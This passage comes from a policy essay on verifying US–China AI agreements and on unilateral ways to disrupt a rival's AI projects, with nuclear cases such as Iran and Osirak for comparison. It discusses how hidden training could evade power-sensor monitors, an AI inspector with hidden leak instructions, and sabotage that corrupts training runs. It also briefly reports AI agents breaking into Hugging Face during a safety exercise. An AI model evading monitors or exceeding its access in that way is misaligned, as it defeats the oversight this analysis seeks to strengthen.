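| Declare chips and sites | A registry that follows each chip from factory to scrapyard | Needs engineering but no new science |
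| Count the chips | Visits to data centres | Ready |
| Confirm where chips are | Timed signals | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Watch what chips compute | Electrical sensors outside the chip | Prototype tested on one chip |
| | Fingerprints of network traffic | Design, not yet built |
| | Tamper-proof meters inside the chip | Needs research |
| Check how a model was trained | Records that a verifier can partly rerun | Needs research |
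| Inspect suspicious places | Short-notice visits | Ordinary visits ready, the most thorough kind not yet feasible |
| Learn from staff | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

A registry is manageable because so few factories make advanced chips. Ansari puts the number at fewer than two dozen in 2023. Cloud companies also keep billing records of how many chips their customers use and for how long. But governments still lack a way to check what companies tell them. The EU places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but it relies on the developers' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical check in the EU, the United States or Britain.

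A nearby server can confirm that a chip is where its owner says by sending it a coded challenge and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is close. Several dozen servers might be enough, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. Inspectors could then visit a sample of sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends visiting only the largest clusters, and suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen racks for tampered monitoring equipment.

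Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded about 23 hours of current. The software was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything different, so the inspector did not have to foresee every way of hiding other work. The software detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of testing, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

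That is a strong result for one chip running a small model. At the same rate, though, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably remove most of them by responding only when many chips triggered alarms together, as they would in a large training run. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to suit the detector. The recording of permitted work is another weakness, because if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training and later miss it without any sign of a fault.

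*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The verifier would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the traffic. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a sealed facility. Computers there would rerun the computing job and compare the results without showing the data to the verifier.

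Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If an operator has falsified a fraction *p* of the records, the probability that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. So 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of how much traffic the site handled.

The design also needs no processor that both sides would have to trust. The operator could see everything that went to the verifier through a splitter in the optical cable, and the two sides would generate the device's random numbers together. Cankaya and colleagues think that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. But the device is meant to stop a secret job's results from leaving through the cables, not to stop the job from running. That may be too late for an intelligence recursion that could run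 inside the building for months.

Meters inside the chips would give the most direct evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to cheat. Secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If the work began now, they would be in place between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip-making may have spread to more countries by then, which would make hardware rules harder to enforce.

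Researchers are also trying to make training leave evidence. A developer could save snapshots of a model as it learns, and a verifier could rerun a few stretches of training to check whether each starting snapshot leads to the next one. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a record that a verifier should be able to check with much less work than repeating the whole run, although the work still grows in proportion to the run's length.

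Until such tools exist, states could make up for much of the missing technology with more physical access, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises. They would let a rival's inspectors into the buildings more often and show them more.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can supply evidence that sensors would miss. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple, with precedents in other fields. How well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A whistleblower might be reporting their own government to a foreign rival, which many states would treat as spying, so the agreement would have to protect whistleblowers. That protection is hard to enforce against the government that is cheating.

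Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary national intelligence. Each could eventually provide evidence by itself, and because the layers are largely independent, one could reveal a violation that another missed. But it will probably be possible to evade the three hardware-based layers until research advances. The monitoring devices would not help with a secret data centre, since nobody would have installed them there. Inspectors would still need satellites, chip records and informants to find one.

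### An inspector that reports only a verdict

Human experts who examine the code and records that these methods produce cannot forget a rival's secrets afterwards. Supporters of MAIM have therefore suggested using an AI inspector, which would analyse the code and commands inside the data centre and send out only a verdict, such as whether the site was building a forbidden kind of model.

Cold War inspectors used a simpler machine for a similar purpose. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that trained experts could check such measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no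 equivalent. This seems too pessimistic about measuring the amount of computing, since Kimpson's sensor also takes a physical measurement. But it fairly describes how hard it is to judge what a model might do, including a model acting as an inspector.

An AI inspector would have to be competent, trustworthy and robust, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and both countries would have to believe that it was. The host would worry that the AI had hidden instructions to copy secrets or slip extra information into its reports. The inspecting country would worry that the host had tampered with the AI or learned how to write code that fooled it. Neither could resolve these worries by examining the model's internals, because the methods for doing so do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. It would be hard to persuade either the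 United States or China to accept an inspector made by the other. Both might sooner trust a narrow program that checks a single claim and that they can read line by line.

Daley notes that a series of compliance reports, even ones that give only a verdict, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with hiring records and satellite images. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

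### Enough to prove compliance, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections expose secrets. States seldom give inspectors full access, even though it could prove their honesty, because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack.

Their model has two states, which can be called the builder and the watcher. The builder could secretly arm. The watcher can offer a peaceful settlement or take some costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces. Let τ be the probability that the watcher detects secret arming in a given period. When spying alone is not good enough, a deal is possible only if

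τ_min ≤ τ_max

Here τ_min is the lowest detection rate that deters the builder from cheating, and τ_max is the highest rate the builder can allow before the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

The minimum comes from comparing what a cheat expects to lose with what it expects to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

A secret effort succeeds in one period with probability λ and costs k. G is how much better off the builder would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and δ is how much the states value the next period compared with this one.

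Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose the states are dividing something worth 10 in each period and value the next period at 90 per cent of the current one, so the whole stream is worth 100. Without a deal the watcher would attack, which would be worth 60 to the watcher and 30 to the builder. A deal would therefore save 10. A builder that succeeded in arming would have prospects worth 90, a gain of 60. Secret arming costs 1 per period and has a 10 per cent chance of success each time:

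0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 − 1

This gives a τ of at least 0.43, so inspectors need at least a 43 per cent chance of catching a cheat in each period.

The maximum depends on what each side could get by abandoning the deal. The builder could shut out the inspectors and start arming, which is worth about 31 here. The watcher could take the whole 10 for one period and attack in the next, using what its inspectors had learned, which is worth 10 + 0.9W if the attack is worth W. A deal is possible only if these two alternatives together are worth no more than the 100 available, so W can be at most about 65. If inspections good enough to catch 43 per cent of cheating raised the value of an attack from 60 to 70, there would be no deal, although both sides would prefer one to war.

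In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This surprising result is a strong argument for funding devices that conceal secrets as well as devices that detect more.

The historical cases fit the model fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They failed to limit air forces because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared its forces were. In the INF talks of the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides agreed only after narrowing the inspections.

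Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Baker and colleagues mention that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as nuclear agreements do. Iraq shows that this presumption can be badly wrong when a state has other secrets to protect.

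### Is AI a good or a bad case?

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are deeply mixed together. Inspectors have to examine a system closely to tell which use it serves, and that examination exposes much else because the uses are so mixed.

For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector who examined a leading AI model's algorithms, training data and uses could learn about both the country's armed forces and its most valuable industry.

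*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more hopeful. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators have managed before. This preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an inspection system early, even if it is incomplete, so that states can quickly fill the gaps once they have the political will.

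Much of this disagreement depends on what the agreement limits. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest for a ban on certain military uses, which would require inspectors to understand what a model is for, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would mainly require them to count chips and measure activity. Since large clusters are hard to hide, Daley places them between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. Even a simple record of chip use, however, could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that better monitoring technology can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage.

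A limit on training is easier to check partly because it covers less of what matters. With a more efficient algorithm, a permitted run could produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities from extra computing after training. An intelligence recursion would involve many AI systems doing research, and sensors might not be able to distinguish much of that work from the ordinary running of a finished model, so inspectors could find full compliance at a site where a recursion was under way.

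Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware or a verifiable mark. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. Distinguishing military from civilian AI could make limits on AI weapons easier to check. It would do less to restrain a race to superintelligence, because a civilian company could build such a system without any military label.

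The leading country also has to want an agreement. Daley assumes that both countries expect to keep developing AI and that neither thinks a small lead will become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would lose by giving its rival warning, and better sensors would not persuade it to join an agreement.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government saw these visits as a chance to spy. The talks failed over this and other disagreements, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

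Daley regards both three and seven visits as political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate. Neither number came from a calculation of how many visits would be enough, and no small number could have proved that there were no secret tests. If there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a bomb, and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the bomb and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If five of the tremors were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28 per cent with three visits and 55 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but they could still miss a test.

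Inspections can deter cheating by making it risky. In the earlier example, a 43 per cent chance of detection was enough. A politician who demands certainty is asking for more than deterrence requires, and some do so because they oppose the agreement. Opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would send out a weaker signal. The effect was real, but estimates of how easily a country could exploit it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose those that made cheating look easiest.

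Daley expects the same argument over AI. Someone will always be able to describe a hidden cluster, or a training run split among several countries, that inspectors might miss. Each scenario creates pressure for more access, which increases the inspected state's fear of spying and leads it to offer less. Better AI could speed up this cycle, because it helps both inspectors and spies.

He recommends that the two countries test possible methods together before negotiating positions harden, and publish how much doubt remains. Scientists did this with methods for monitoring nuclear tests, but the work took two decades. The work for AI would have to be much quicker, and so would the inspections themselves. Discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model would still provide information, but too late to serve as a warning.

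### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China have not yet begun negotiating over inspections. They discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and on 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that it had been set up. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that he also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

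The incident channel would carry what each government chose to tell the other, without verification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If agents like these entered a Chinese government network, a prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But Beijing would have to take Washington's word for it, and would be less likely to do so when trust between them was low.

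The talks also provide some information. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may be a good reason for Washington to attend, but this kind of benefit also makes a rival guarded.

In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither statement includes a way to check whether the countries comply.

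Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times. It would probably object to a cap on training, since a cap could fix the American lead in place. It might not object to an agreement to declare large training runs, because China would be free to continue its own, and a follower has more to gain from warning of its rival's runs than a leader does.

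Britain's proposal comes closest to verification. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. One of the four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* calls this "independent verification of development".

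The compact has no published procedure for inspections so far. Its independent experts would check companies, but a rival government would also want to know what the other state was hiding. Washington may also not want the compact. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these details may show how much access the experts would have.

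## Unilateral disruption: from cyberattack to air strike

Because the United States and China have no inspection agreement, a government that thought its rival was close to a breakout would have to accept the danger or try to stop the project alone. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the ways of stopping it from least to most escalatory. The first is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker spoils a model's training. The next is an overt cyberattack on a data centre or the power plant that supplies it, followed by a physical strike on either. The last is wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary, because they expect quieter sabotage to work.

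### What each rung could achieve

No government has publicly admitted attacking a rival's training run, so the delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Rung | What it could delay | How visible it is | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | One model, by days to months | May look like an ordinary fault | None until the victim finds out, then probably sabotage in return |
| Overt cyberattack | Work at one site until engineers repair it | The victim notices at once but may not know who did it | Cyberattacks or sanctions |
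| Physical strike | Everything at the site, by months or years | Obvious to the whole world | Military attack |
| Wider hostilities | Possibly a whole country's AI industry | Obvious to the whole world | War, with a risk of nuclear use |

Sabotage that goes unnoticed can waste more work than an attack that is obvious at once. Developers save snapshots of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. Suppose engineers save a snapshot every day of a 100-day run. If the power failed on day 90, they would lose at most a day of training, plus the time needed for repairs. But if a saboteur spoiled the model on day 20 and nobody noticed until day 90, the engineers would have to return to the snapshot from day 20 and repeat 70 days of work. The saboteur, however, may not be able to tell whether the damage is working or whether the engineers have already found it. If they never find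 it, they might put a faulty model into use, which would be a bad outcome for anyone worried about AI safety.

Cyberattacks have mostly failed to achieve the large strategic goals some people expected of them. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, blames this mainly on a shortage of human experts, and expects AI to ease the shortage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons. But a training run is a much smaller target than a society, so this record doesn't show that sabotaging one would fail.

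International law also treats cyberattacks and air strikes differently. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that if the United States corrupted the data China uses to train AI, this would probably not count as a use of force, though it could still be unlawful if it amounted to coercing China. They also think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to qualify as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. An air strike is plainly a use of force, so by their reasoning a preventive strike on a Chinese data centre would be illegal unless the UN Security Council authorised it, whereas careful data tampering, which is also harder to trace, might be legal.

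### Do export controls count?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, describes the controls as unilateral and extraterritorial, meaning they also bind companies outside America. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy: the controls limit China's supply of compute, while industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad increase America's.

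Export controls have the same aim as sabotage, which is to slow a rival that has not agreed to be slowed. But they are not covert, cyber or military, so they fall outside the definition of unilateral disruption and belong just below the bottom of the ladder. They also work more slowly, because they limit the chips a rival can buy in future without affecting the ones it already has. If an American president learned that China had begun an intelligence recursion, an export ban imposed the next day would not stop it.

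Retaliation has tended to be economic as well. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip rules, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. The ban does harm, but it is a much milder response than a missile strike.

The evidence on how much the controls have slowed China is mixed. China has gained far less compute than the United States since they began, but part of that gap comes from enormous spending by American companies. Smuggling has narrowed the gap and Washington has repeatedly loosened the rules, so nobody has seen what strict and stable controls would do.

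The gap in quality between the best models is harder to measure, but DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models despite the shortage of chips. The controls therefore seem to have limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. In an intelligence recursion that amount could matter a great deal, because a country with more chips could run more copies of its AI researchers.

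The export controls also give China a reason to replace what it cannot buy. *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Chan, 2026), testimony given to Congress in April, describes a Chinese effort to build everything from chips to finished applications. Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls did not start this effort, but they removed much of the foreign competition facing Chinese chipmakers. If the effort succeeds, Washington will lose its mildest tool for slowing China and may more seriously consider disruption, from cyberattacks to air strikes.

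### Sabotage, inspections and bombing in Iran

Iran's nuclear programme is the best-documented case of states trying to hold back another country's technology, because its opponents have tried nearly every method. The programme depends on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent.

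Stuxnet was malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years. Sceptics replied that Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered and kept growing.

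According to the Perry World House article, even an AGI would have no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to outside networks. Stuxnet got into such computers at Natanz, but there may still be no reliable way in, since the operation took years of work by two of the world's most capable intelligence services.

In July 2015 Iran and six powers agreed instead to limit Iran's nuclear programme. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors monitored compliance and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began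 to exceed the limits in 2019.

Later sabotage had a worse result than Stuxnet. In April 2021 a power failure, which Corn and Jensen attribute to Israel, disrupted Natanz. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet, and presented this as its response. Iran was negotiating with Washington at the time and may have wanted the leverage anyway, but the attack gave it an occasion to take a step that damaging more equipment could not reverse.

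By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency's inspectors planned to visit the next day. But Israel began bombing that day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

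American estimates of the delay varied widely. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon settled on up to two years. The estimates may partly measure different things, since Iran could make a bomb from its existing stock without restoring the whole industry.

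The outside world also lost most of its view of the programme because of the bombing. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, and that by the end of that month the IAEA had withdrawn them all for their safety. *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material* (Ahmadova, 2025) reports that the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for inspections after the attacks. By November, the IAEA (2025) told its board, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed, but they never got back into the bombed ones.

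A new war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later hit nuclear sites again. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It had access only to the Bushehr power station, and did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly adds that this lack of access is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

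The bombing seems to have delayed Iran's enrichment industry for longer than the leaked assessment predicted. In autumn 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But it took a second campaign to prevent repairs, and Grossi's inspectors could not enter the sites to check. Iran says it will not admit them until the war has permanently ended. Iran's opponents have therefore gained time but lost track of the 440 kilograms of uranium that worried them most.

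### Did bombing Iraq's reactor help?

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. Many people regarded the strike as a complete success because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and never got a bomb.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised programme to build a weapon before the attack, and that the attack triggered a secret one. The attack also deprived Iraq of a possible source of plutonium, so the new programme had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

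So the strike reduced Iraq's ability to build a bomb in the short run but increased its desire for one. Defenders can fairly reply that Saddam Hussein might have decided to build a bomb anyway, and would then have had a reactor to help him. We can't know whether he would have, but the attack clearly moved the effort out of sight. IAEA inspectors and French technicians had been present at Osirak, whereas outsiders discovered the size of the secret programme only after the 1991 war.

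Outsiders saw little of Iraq's secret programme during the 1980s, so the absence of visible rebuilding in Iran is less reassuring. The comparison is limited because Iran has suffered two bombing campaigns in nine months and has reason to expect a third, while Israel did not return to bomb Iraq's secret programme. A state that wants a lasting delay may have to keep attacking, or use the time it has gained to negotiate an agreement.

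An AI programme might recover faster than a nuclear one. Bombs can destroy chips, which are expensive and in short supply, but the algorithms and the people who understand them would probably survive elsewhere. An attack might also lead a government that had treated AI as one industry among many to make it a national priority, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme. China could be such a government, since Chan says its policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for AGI.

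### The strikes on data centres in March 2026

Until 2026 the bombing of data centres was mostly hypothetical. At the start of March, after the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to SBE News (2026). American and Israeli forces responded on 5 March by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Iranian state media also published a list of further targets, which it called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including sites run by Microsoft and Google.

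Civilians in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon urged its customers to copy their data to other regions. Just Security noted that Amazon's Emirati sites were still not working normally eleven days after the attacks.

Any military effect is much less clear. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify how the centres supported enemy forces, though striking them seems an unlikely way to find out. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* states that the strikes knocked American warfighting systems offline. But Just Security found no public information on whether the strikes affected American military operations, and The Intercept (2026) reported that the effect was unknown.

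Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes data centres as guarded against intruders but not against drones and missiles. The attacks support this, though Asia Times (2026) warns against treating them as a fundamental change in warfare. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates, and although air defences intercepted the vast majority, a few were always likely to hit something valuable.

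The case is also an imperfect guide to a strike on an AI project. These sites ran cloud services for banks and shops, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a model. The countries involved were already at war, so we can infer little from the strikes about how a nuclear power would react if a rival bombed one of its data centres in peacetime. The strikes do show that a government under attack will hit data centres, and that its enemy may hit data centres in return within days.

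The attacks also showed how hard it is to judge whether a data centre may lawfully be attacked. The laws of war protect one that serves only civilians, but one that also serves an army can be a lawful target. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains that an attacker usually cannot tell which kind it is facing, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where they keep each customer's data. A site that trains a frontier model and also serves hospitals would be just as hard to classify.

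### Should America prepare to stop a Chinese AGI?

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, brought the ladder into mainstream policy debate in Washington with *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The report considers what each country might do at different stages, including one in which China is close to AGI or already has it. Stokes writes that a "laggard state", the country that is behind, could attack the leader's systems through computer networks or send people to sabotage them. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation because states already tolerate a good deal of hacking without treating it as war.

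Stokes's last option is bombing. "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," he writes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He calls this the most dangerous choice and the most likely to escalate. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* reports that it would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

Stokes recommends a practice exercise in which officials would explore what might lead Washington to act against a Chinese AGI project and how it could do so, though some headlines made this sound like a call to bomb China. He also wants Washington to prepare to steal or copy the technology if China develops AGI first, and to put AGI on the agenda of its talks with Beijing. The report assumes AGI only for the sake of argument and takes no position on whether it will arrive, although Wilkins and TechRadar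 both write that it treats AGI as inevitable.

Other criticisms are harder to dismiss. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Stokes partly anticipates the first question by arguing in the report that Washington should start working out what intelligence would justify aggressive measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. That would be useful, but it would not make the intelligence available. He also concedes that AGI might not emerge at a single, observable moment.

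Dir.bg objects that the report does not work through China's likely response to bombing. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, likens talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and stresses that both countries are nuclear powers. The editorial does not commit Beijing to anything, but it suggests that Chinese officials may read contingency planning as a sign of intent.

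Stokes himself may offer the strongest argument against a strike. He writes that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If he is right, a state that bombed a rival to prevent AGI would risk nuclear war to stop a dominance that might never come. His argument is weaker against cyber sabotage, which carries less risk. It does not settle whether threatening either one would deter China.

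### Backups, dispersal and burial

A state that expects an attack will prepare for it, and the cheapest way is to keep copies of model weights. A large model's weights take up only terabytes, so a company can cheaply store them in several cities. A bomb would then destroy the computers but not the model. However, each copy gives spies another target, and backups don't replace lost chips.

Spare computing capacity is more expensive. Suppose a company has several data centres of equal size and wants to keep working at full strength after losing one. With two sites, it must own twice the capacity it needs. With five it needs 25 per cent extra, and with ten about 11 per cent:

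extra capacity = 1 ÷ (number of sites − 1)

Cloud companies already work like this because fires and cut cables also put data centres out of action. Philip Wray, an insurance executive quoted by Egypt Independent, says redundancy is the main protection because data centres are in effect giant warehouses, and little can be done to harden them against bombs and drones. But a bank's website is much easier to move than a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips. There may be no other cluster large enough, and a company short of chips will be very reluctant to leave any idle.

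Dispersal means splitting the work among more and smaller sites, so that no single attack can stop it. But the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they spend more time waiting when they are far apart. Every site also needs its own power, cooling and staff. For these reasons, the industry is moving towards fewer, larger sites. The Modern War Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, warns that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses. It adds that, unlike the Gulf sites, data centres deep inside the United States or China have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

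Burying a facility protects it best against bombs but takes the longest. Iran was building Fordow by 2007 and started enriching uranium there only around the end of 2011. The United States later dropped 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on the site. Israel had neither these bombs nor the aircraft to carry them. A large AI data centre would be harder to bury than Fordow because it uses far more electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Its power lines and cooling equipment would still have to reach the surface, where satellites could see them. CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier* describes a "bunkerization" of AI infrastructure after the Gulf strikes, though so far this seems to be more an idea than a building programme.

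These defences can make an attack more likely while they are under construction. When Iran was moving centrifuges into Fordow, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" in which bombing would no longer work. A rival that sees a data centre going underground may likewise conclude that it has to attack before the work is finished. Small sites are also hard to find from space, so a country that scattered its chips to survive an attack would leave its rival with less evidence that it was doing nothing wrong.

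None of this offers much protection from an insider, since a saboteur with a staff pass could corrupt a model whether it is kept in a bunker or a warehouse.

### Sabotage, accident or a rogue AI?

Large training runs break down often, even without sabotage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. A saboteur could hide among these faults, but a nervous government could also mistake a series of ordinary failures for sabotage.

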